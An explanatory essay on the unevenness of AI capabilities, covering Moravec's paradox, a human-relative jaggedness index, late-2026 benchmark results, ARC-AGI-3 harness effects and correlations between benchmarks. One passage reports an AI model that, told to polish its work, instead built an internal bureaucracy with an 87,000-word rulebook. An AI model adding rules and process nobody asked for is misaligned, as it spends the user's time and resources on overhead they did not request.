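# Jagged AI capabilities: what performance in one domain tells us about another

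## What does it mean to call an AI system's abilities jagged?

An AI system's capabilities are jagged when it is much better at some tasks than at others, and its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs markedly from the pattern in people. Metz (2026) gives two examples in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI correctly answered five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. A few months later, a software engineer told several leading chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk, a mistake that no person capable of solving the olympiad problems would make.

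This matters because people constantly make cross-domain inferences, which are conclusions about ability in one domain based on performance in another. A domain is a family of tasks that people group together, such as coding, mathematics or fiction. A company that has seen a model write good code may wonder whether to trust it with contracts, and a forecaster who has read the model's weak short stories may doubt that it could do research. Such inferences about people often work fairly well, but whether they work for AI systems is an empirical question.

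### How models learn and how researchers score them

Most of the systems in question are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, or parameters, that turn an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The essay *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes pre-training, the first stage of training. The network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the actual last word more probable. After enough repetitions on web pages, books and transcripts, the network can write fluently on almost any subject.

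Everything after that is post-training, which shapes how the model answers and which skills it shows. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, described the usual order of the stages in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025). Developers fine-tune the model on supervised examples, then train it on human workers' preferences between rival answers. In 2025 they added a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This stage relies on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or by running a program's tests. Karpathy credited reinforcement learning with most of that year's gains in capability, and thought it made abilities "spike" near the domains where such checking is possible.

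Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM-8K, one of the older ones, consists of more than eight thousand primary-school word problems. A score of 80% is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers often compare it with a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The group needs to be stated because average adults and experts can score very differently. Benchmark scores can also misrepresent a model's ability in the domain the benchmark is named after. The Yale Review essay reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that the earlier problems were in its training data.

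### From Moravec's paradox to jagged intelligence

The observation predates language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) roughly estimated that the average computer of the day was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the physical world. His university had built desk-sized machines that played chess at grandmaster level, but a robot that could pick up the pieces was still complex and unreliable.

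Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years but on abstract thought for perhaps a hundred thousand, so people are excellent at the old skills without noticing and rather poor at the new ones. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) later pictured human abilities as a landscape and advancing computers as a flood slowly rising over it. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction were on the peaks.

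In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) defends a moderate version of the paradox, in which a task's difficulty for people correlates at best weakly with its difficulty for machines. He argues that this surprises us because people judge a task to be hard when the best performers are far better than the typical one, as in chess or mathematical research. Skills that evolution has heavily optimised vary little from person to person, so they look easy however complex they are.

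The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is much more skeptical of Moravec's paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks, and that researchers' choice of which tasks to discuss could produce the pattern by itself. Plenty of tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and plenty are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find neither kind worth discussing. They focus instead on tasks like football, which is easy for people and hard for machines, and searching the web, which is the reverse, so what is easy for people seems hard for machines and vice versa. He also notes that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until performance improved sharply around 2012. His objection seems right about the strong form of the paradox, which says that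 machine difficulty is the inverse of human difficulty. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that human difficulty is an unreliable guide to machine difficulty. It also implies that any measure of unevenness depends on which tasks someone chose to include.

The word "jagged" comes from an experiment on office work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course in how to prompt it. They also split the consultants between two kinds of work, and used pretests to place one within GPT-4's abilities and the other beyond them.

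The task within GPT-4's reach was to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch, in 18 steps from brainstorming to a press release. Compared with consultants without AI, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked 25.1% faster, and human graders scored their work 32% higher on average. (Ethan Mollick, a co-author, gave an early figure of 40% for quality in his post *Centaurs and Cyborgs*; the 32% figure is from the version published in a journal in 2026.) The task beyond GPT-4's reach was a business case in which consultants had to decide which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes that contained details the spreadsheet lacked. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the course. Graders who did not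 know the right answer still found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones.

The study established that experts in their own field, working on familiar kinds of tasks, often failed to notice where the model stopped being reliable. It measured people using a model, not the model alone, and the task beyond the frontier was a single case that the researchers had designed to make GPT-4 fail. We therefore can't infer from it how much office work lay outside the frontier in 2023, let alone how much does now.

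Karpathy introduced the phrase "jagged intelligence" in *Jagged Intelligence* (2024), a post from July of that year. He observed that the best models could solve complex mathematics problems yet get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. They could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlapped. They also failed at tic-tac-toe, which Narayanan gives as an example of a task that is easy for both people and machines. A few lines of ordinary code play it perfectly, so whether a task is "easy for AI" depends on which AI one means. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, reports that Mollick replied within three minutes to point out the consultant study, and that Karpathy conceded he might have come across it.

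The consultants' frontier separated tasks where AI helps a worker from tasks where it does harm. Karpathy shifted the meaning slightly by describing the model itself. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses the term in a third sense, for failures that are "local" and "opaque". It starts with a model that answers one prompt correctly and a similar-looking one wrongly, with full confidence. This unevenness makes every benchmark score a little less trustworthy, but it exists inside a single domain, so it is different from being strong at code and weak at fiction.

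### Jagged compared with whom?

Karpathy's post contrasted models with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities he described as "all highly correlated" and improving together from birth to adulthood. By the end of 2025 he had softened this view. In his review of the year, he approvingly shared a drawing that showed human intelligence as jagged too, in its own way.

The later view, which measures jaggedness against human abilities, is the better one. Human abilities are themselves uneven. Nearly everyone can pick out every cat in a photograph, but almost no one can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head. We don't find this strange because we all share it. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines jaggedness as "an inherently anthropocentric concept". Under this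 definition, a model with the same peaks and valleys as the human baseline counts as smooth, however uneven it is in absolute terms. A machine equally good at spotting cats and multiplying ten-digit numbers would therefore count as jagged.

### The jaggedness index

*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (May 2026) described the systematic study of jaggedness as still at an early stage. For measurement, the proposal by Morris and colleagues is the clearest place to start, because it expresses the definition as a calculation.

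Take a set of N tasks. For each task i, let x be the model's score, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of people's scores on the same task. The model's z-score is then

z = (x − μ) / σ

which is the number of human standard deviations by which the model stands above or below the human mean. Some z-scores would be enormous (a computer's at arithmetic, say), so the method clips them: anything above a limit C becomes C, and anything below −C becomes −C. Morris and colleagues use C = 3 as their example. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores around their own mean, z̄:

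J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z − z̄)² ]

A J of 0 means that the model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount on every task. J does not measure how good the model is overall, so a model that is far behind people by the same amount on every task gets the same score as one that is far ahead. The largest possible value is C.

The worked example uses two Google models and two benchmarks. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics exam with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

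| | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 64.2% (22.8) | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20, so z = 1.99 | 41%, so z = −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, so z = 2.29 | 75%, so z = 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score in mathematics is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, which puts it in roughly the top 3% of the comparison group if human scores follow a normal distribution. Its z-score in visual reasoning is −1.02, in about the bottom 16%. With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores, so (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 gives 1.50. The newer model improved on both tests, but far more on the visual reasoning puzzles, and J fell to 0.91. Morris and colleagues present these results as an illustration of the method, and two tasks are too few to show that Google's models, let alone models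 in general, are becoming less jagged.

The index's most serious flaw is the limit C, which hides any unevenness above it. Suppose a model stands 4 standard deviations above people in coding and 40 above them in arithmetic. With C = 3, both scores become 3 and J is 0, the value for a perfectly smooth model. The same happens whenever every score reaches the limit, which is a real drawback when models are passing people in one domain after another. Morris and colleagues admit that the limit is "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99th (a z-score of 2.3). That would give C a clearer meaning, but differences above it would still be lost.

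The tests also have ceilings. A model with full marks on both would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and a J of 0.47, so it would still count as slightly jagged. Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain only half a standard deviation in mathematics but more than two and a half on the puzzles, which probably accounts for some of the apparent smoothing.

J also depends on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics scores are relative to experts, and the puzzle scores are relative to people in general. If average adults had taken the mathematics exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score might well have reached the limit of 3, which would have raised its J from 1.50 to 2.01. The baseline is also an average over many people, and individuals differ from it. A mathematician three standard deviations above the mean in mathematics and average at visual puzzles has a J of 1.5, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. We would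 need to know how J varies among individual people, on many more than two tasks, before calling a model unusually jagged.

### Levels, rates and whole jobs

A single index cannot settle whether cross-domain inference works, partly because people use the same evidence for quite different conclusions.

People sometimes infer a model's current level of ability in one domain from its current level in another. For example, someone may see that a model writes well and conclude that it is also good at chemistry. The Yale Review essay says that one kind of skill can often predict similar ones in people, but cannot in AI. Researchers can test this claim by checking whether the models that lead on one benchmark also tend to lead on others.

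Separate evidence is needed to infer one ability's rate of progress from another's, for example to expect research ability to improve as quickly as coding has. Two abilities can be at very different levels and still improve at the same rate, or start at the same level and then diverge. Between the two Gemini models, mathematics rose by 0.30 human standard deviations and visual reasoning by 1.49, so extrapolating from mathematics, the stronger ability, would have badly underestimated the gain in visual reasoning. Extrapolation can also overestimate progress. The economist Joshua Gans told Metz that coding "is not representative of everything AI does", because developers can so easily check whether code works.

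The inference from a task to a whole job is riskier still, because most jobs are bundles of tasks and a model may handle only some of them. In Metz's example, pocket calculators could beat any accountant at addition from the 1960s onwards but did not replace accountants. Depending on the job, automating some tasks may free a worker for better things, as the economist Alex Imas suggested to Metz, or everything else may depend on the tasks that remain. The consultants with the brand case had to choose a brand and then argue for it. GPT-4 made their arguments more persuasive, but more of them recommended the wrong brand.

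## How uneven are the strongest models at the end of 2026?

The two strongest models on general release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked them first and second on an index that combines many benchmarks (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

The strongest models are furthest ahead of people in mathematics. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted the news in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describing a proof made via Claude in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new model had also solved two open problems in black hole physics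 and had put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, the best-known benchmark for hard mathematics. Its top level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems on which most people would presumably score zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98% on this tier. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI gave a more exact figure of 97.6%, and reported that the best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025.

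The results are different for paid work. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, grades a model's changes to a software project on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. Metz wrote in April that models were not very good at seeing how a piece of code fits into a larger application, and FrontierCode tests this weakness more directly than older coding tests do. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that clients paid for. A model's score is the share of projects on which its result is at least as good as the human professional's. The percentages below are from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

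| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Write code a maintainer would accept | 49.1 | 32.4 | 45.5 | 42.8 |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects | 41.3 | 17.9 | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Operate a computer | 89.3 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 79.5 |
| RoboDojo Sim | Control a simulated two-armed robot | 64.9 | 27.6 | 39.4 | 29.8 |
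| Chartography | Read charts without tools | 73.4 | 44.8 | 64.4 | 71.0 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Do office work, scored against a checklist | 66.1 | 61.5 | 61.2 | 52.0 |

The scores in a column can't be compared directly, because test designers choose how hard to make their tasks. A score of 40% on one test can be a greater achievement than 90% on another, so the scores don't show that Fable 5.2 is twice as good at operating a computer as at freelance work. Comparing models with people, as the jaggedness index does, requires human scores, and Anthropic gives none alongside these. Only the Remote Labor Index has a human standard built in, and Fable 5.2 falls short of the professional on nearly three in five of its projects.

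Reading across the rows is safer. Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's scores on freelance projects and robot control, but gained only about five or six points on office work and operating a computer. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are level on freelance projects, but Opus 5.5 is nine points ahead on office work and GPT-6 Astra is nearly seven ahead on charts. The gain in robotics is striking because Moravec expected hand-eye coordination to be among the last human abilities that computers would reach. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the model improved even on robot tasks outside its training.

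How a test is graded can also change which model looks better. On the office-work benchmark, Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by five points when graded against the checklist. When judges compare finished work, Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1800 to 1785. The lead is tiny (by the usual rating formula, Opus 5.5 would win about 52% of comparisons), but Mowshowitz notes the same order on another benchmark where a judge evaluates the result.

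### How ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to 79%

Some weaknesses have disappeared quickly. The best AI agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index when Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, which the AI researcher François Chollet released in March 2026.

The test consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, took its human baseline from about 500 members of the public not selected for skill at puzzles, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that baseline, so a model that wins with many wasted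 actions loses points.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, meaning that every game has been solved by someone, not that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organisation dropped or revised any game that proved too difficult, and that at least two people independently beat each remaining game. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the logs of the testing sessions that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

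The leading models scored under 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. Soon afterwards, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two of them. The table shows later results, with each model's best score in the standard test setup and, where ARC Prize has published one, in a setup adapted to the model.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
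| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the two GPT-6.2 Astra scores from ARC Prize, and Mowshowitz's article on Fable 5.2 gives that model's 79%. Both models scored well above the average tester's 48%, but that estimate is for the public games, and most of the models' scores are for games that ARC Prize keeps partly private.

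In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people, even once they could finish the games.

### Why one model scores both 70% and 100%

The two setups differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to its task. A harness shows the model each new state of the game, carries out the model's actions, and controls how much of the earlier game the model can still see.

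GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, although it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI investigated and found that the test harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of the record.

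OpenAI then ran the public games while keeping the model's reasoning and using compaction, which replaces an overlong history with a summary. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted one, where the 96.7% came with reasoning effort set to "none". For this model, at least, retaining earlier work improved scores far more than raising the reasoning effort did.

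The harness doesn't fully explain the results. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below the average tester even with its memory restored. If ARC Prize used the same standard harness in both tests, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra added 55 points without a better harness.

Other developers have made large gains with their own harnesses. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, reports a score of 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, whose listed score was 30.16%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that scored 75.56% on a public competition's leaderboard using an open model compressed to run on a single graphics card. The agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which they could consult after the conversation had grown too long. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the competition's winner,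 Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

So a model's score is always its score with a particular harness, and the right harness depends on the question. The standard harness is good for comparing models with each other because it gives them all the same memory. The adapted harness seems fairer to me for comparing models with people, since the human testers could remember their thoughts between moves.

A harness can also give a model tools that the human testers lacked. In another setup, GPT-6 Astra could run its own code, and for one game it wrote a maze solver and a program that predicted patrol movements. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, and that such results reflect the model and its tools together. A company deciding whether to use the model would want that combined result, but it is less informative about how the model compares with an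 unaided person.

### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

ARC Prize does not consider GPT-6 Astra an artificial general intelligence (AGI), partly because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant study, tried Fable 5.2 on messier tasks before its release.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) uses AGI to mean an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that a person can do with a computer. This definition excludes physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. By this fairly modest standard, he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

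Much of what Mollick saw impressed him. From a single prompt, the model turned a small USB keyboard into a games console and wrote six games for it. He could find no public instructions for the conversion. Asked to launch a business, the model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople which parks and water projects were about to go out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick teaches entrepreneurship, and he would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had given him the plan at the end of a semester. He stopped before the model had to run the business, so we don't know if it could have.

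The gaps were clearest when he asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was a fifteen-week website with tests, which was accurate but joyless. When he asked for something beautiful, it made a children's game with bells to ring. The model also confidently explained why a poem's rhythm mattered without considering what Auden had said about it.

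Mollick checked the finished site, as did several other AI models, and they found no major errors. He therefore thinks the jaggedness is now a shortage of taste and judgment rather than a matter of simple errors or hallucinations (made-up statements). Such a shortage is harder to describe and easier to argue about. He isn't sure whether he was seeing a weakness, a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted.

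I think the most telling detail is that the model corrected each problem in minutes but detected none of them itself. That matters a great deal if the plan is to leave the model unsupervised for a week.

*沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes what happened when Mollick did leave Fable 5.2 working for days. It directed a group of other agents and built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days, but their quality was very mixed. He told it to stop making new worlds and polish the ones it had. When he later sent agents to check on it, they found it had set up an internal bureaucracy with an 87,000-word rulebook.

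These are one user's experiences with tasks he chose, so they don't show that plain mistakes are rare in general. It would be useful to know how many of Fable 5.2's failures on the Remote Labor Index are lapses of taste and how many are plain mistakes. Poor judgment isn't confined to Anthropic's model, either. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought was gone. If he is right, a weakness can come back in a newer and otherwise stronger model.

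### Which simple failures are left?

Several of the models' famous weaknesses are gone. Chatbots used to miscount the r's in "strawberry", but an interviewer in Sana Labs' *Ethan Mollick* mentions that ChatGPT now counts them correctly. Metz reported in April 2026 that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 had disappeared.

There seems to be no published test of the November 2026 models on the question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby repair shop (often told with a car wash instead). A correct answer now wouldn't prove much anyway, because the question has been in the newspapers and newer models may well have been trained on it and its answer. Testing whether models still overlook obvious practical facts would require new questions of the same kind.

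The failures that can still be measured are more mundane. Fable 5.2 still gets more than a quarter of the chart-reading questions wrong when it has no tools, and it fails about one in nine of the computer tasks. Speed is also a limitation. In OpenAI's simulations on an earlier version of the computer-use test, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%.

### Which tests get noticed?

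All these scores come from tests that evaluators still considered worth running in 2026. ARC Prize designs its benchmarks to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so it looks for tasks that people can do and models can't. Once models can do them, it starts work on harder ones. Epoch AI has declared Tier 4 of FrontierMath saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models. Artificial Analysis is adding harder tasks to its robotics benchmark, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scores 79 and Fable 5.2 scores 75. FrontierCode and OSWorld are already in their second versions.

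Published lists of benchmark results make the models' abilities look more even than they are. In Anthropic's full list, every percentage for Fable 5.2, or for the version of it with fewer safeguards, is between 41% and 90%. Such a list leaves out the many tasks that models do almost perfectly, because nobody reports them any more, and the tasks that models do very badly, because those results don't help to promote a model.

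Anecdotes have the opposite bias. The car question spread because the chatbots got it wrong, and people rarely share the thousands of equally easy questions they get right. Narayanan's objection to Moravec's paradox also applies here.

The same selection probably exaggerates how quickly weaknesses are fixed. ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index measured particular weaknesses, giving developers scores to track and try to raise. There is no comparable score for a model's ability to notice that a website about Auden is dull.

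## When a model is better in one domain, is it usually better in others?

In almost every large collection of benchmark results, models that score well on one test tend to score well on the others, and they do so more consistently than people do on tests of mental ability. But much of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, and it is weaker among models of similar age. We also can't infer from it whether a model is good by human standards in either domain.

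### Correlation and the general factor

Statisticians measure how closely two sets of scores agree with the correlation coefficient, r. Suppose that each model in a group has a score x on one benchmark and y on another, and let x̄ and ȳ be the group's averages. Then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

A model adds a positive amount to the top of the fraction if it is above average on both benchmarks or below average on both, and a negative amount if it is above average on one and below average on the other. Dividing by the bottom keeps r between −1 and 1. The scores lie exactly on a rising straight line when r is 1 and on a falling one when r is −1, and they have no straight-line relationship when r is 0. A rank correlation is the same calculation applied to the models' places in each ranking, so it ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. This suits benchmarks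 because gaining five points near the top of the scale can be much harder than gaining five in the middle.

Twelve benchmarks have 66 pairwise correlations, too many to take in at once, so analysts condense them with principal component analysis. They first rescale the scores so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. The second is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If all the benchmarks correlate positively with each other, they all get positive weights in the first component, and a model's value on it is much like an average score.

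The higher the correlations, the more of the total variation the first component accounts for. In the simple case where every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r,

share of the first component = [1 + (K − 1) × r] / K

For twelve benchmarks the share is 8% if they are unrelated, 54% if r is 0.5 and 82% if r is 0.8.

Psychologists have analysed people's test scores in this way for more than a century. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, traces the practice to Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that scores on different mental tests correlate positively and proposed a single "general intelligence" behind them. Many researchers use factor analysis, which is similar to component analysis but sets aside variation specific to one test, including measurement error. A general factor is a dimension that accounts for much of the variation between models across many benchmarks.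 It is only a summary of the scores. Correlations can't show whether it reflects one underlying ability or developers' separate investments in many, because that depends on how the models were trained.

### How closely do benchmarks agree?

The best-known early result comes from *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), which compared 591 models from a public repository on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and everyday reasoning. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people on a typical set of mental tests. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation between models, compared with the usual 40% to 50% for people.

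This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The 12 tests included no spatial puzzles, and many of them came from one large exam collection, so high correlations like the 0.97 between European history and US history are to be expected. Ilić and Gignac accept that the narrow choice of tests may have inflated the factor. They also point out that people get tired and lose concentration, which makes human scores noisier and so lowers the correlations between them.

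Noise affects models' scores too, especially on short tests. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions, one with 51 questions and the other with 41. Both sets cover the same domain, so a low correlation is weak evidence that two tests measure different abilities.

Later work on stronger models has mostly found the same strong agreement. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or "other") and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

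Epoch AI describes the correlations across categories as nearly as high as those within them. The gap looks larger if we square the correlations, which gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. That share is 62% within categories and 46% across them. Still, a model's rank in coding clearly helps predict its rank in mathematics.

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026), the most recent large analysis, includes tests that imitate paid work. It used a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026, in which 96 entries had scores on all 12 benchmarks (a few were the same model at different reasoning settings). The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variation.

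Zhu then hid one of the four work benchmarks at a time and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden ones. Predictions from the models' release timing and scale alone accounted for 46%, so the average was informative well beyond how new or large a model was. The test was somewhat easier than predicting paid work from exam questions, because the predictors still included the other three work benchmarks.

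In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tried something similar with many more benchmarks. They collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering only 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest, using a method that accounts for the model's general level, the benchmark's difficulty and two further dimensions. The median error was 4.6 points, or 4.8 when they used just five scores from a newly released model to predict its others.

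Predictions with an error of that size can separate strong models from weak ones, but they're less useful for choosing between the best models, which are often about that far apart. For example, Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by five points on checklist-graded office work. That error is a median, so half the predictions missed by more. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report that two components explain over 90% of the variation, but this comes from small blocks of their data with no missing scores. One block has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and six models can't differ along more than five dimensions, however many benchmarks there are.

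### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because benchmarks agree so well, Epoch AI combines several dozen of them into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The combination has to cope with the fact that models released years apart have rarely taken the same tests. Epoch AI therefore fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark. In symbols,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

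where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fitting procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so a model that has taken only hard tests can share a scale with one that has taken only easy tests, as long as other models link the two sets.

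The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. A highly specialised model may score low even if it is excellent in its own domain.

The index ranks models much as the individual benchmarks do, with a median rank correlation of 0.90. Epoch AI acknowledges that this agreement is partly circular, because the index is built from the same benchmarks. But the lowest correlation is only 0.46, so even a benchmark that contributes to the index can rank models quite differently from it.

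### Newer models are better at almost everything

Suppose that three older models and three newer ones take two tests:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Older model 1 | 20 | 50 |
| Older model 2 | 30 | 40 |
| Older model 3 | 40 | 30 |
| Newer model 1 | 80 | 90 |
| Newer model 2 | 90 | 80 |
| Newer model 3 | 100 | 70 |

The average is 60 on both tests. The numerator of r is 3,200, and the two sums under the square root are 5,800 and 2,800, so r across all the models is 3,200 / 4,030, or 0.79. Within each cohort of models released at about the same time, however, every ten-point gain on test A comes with a ten-point loss on test B, so r is −1, even though the overall r would look like strong evidence that the two abilities go together.

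Both correlations are correct, but they suit different decisions. Someone replacing an old model with a new one can safely expect better results on both tests. But for someone choosing among the three newer models for test B, the leader on test A is the worst choice.

Real collections of scores carry the same risk. Epoch AI warns that a wide spread of release dates raises its correlations. One of its measures is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. The results for this measure range from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two models in the same order.

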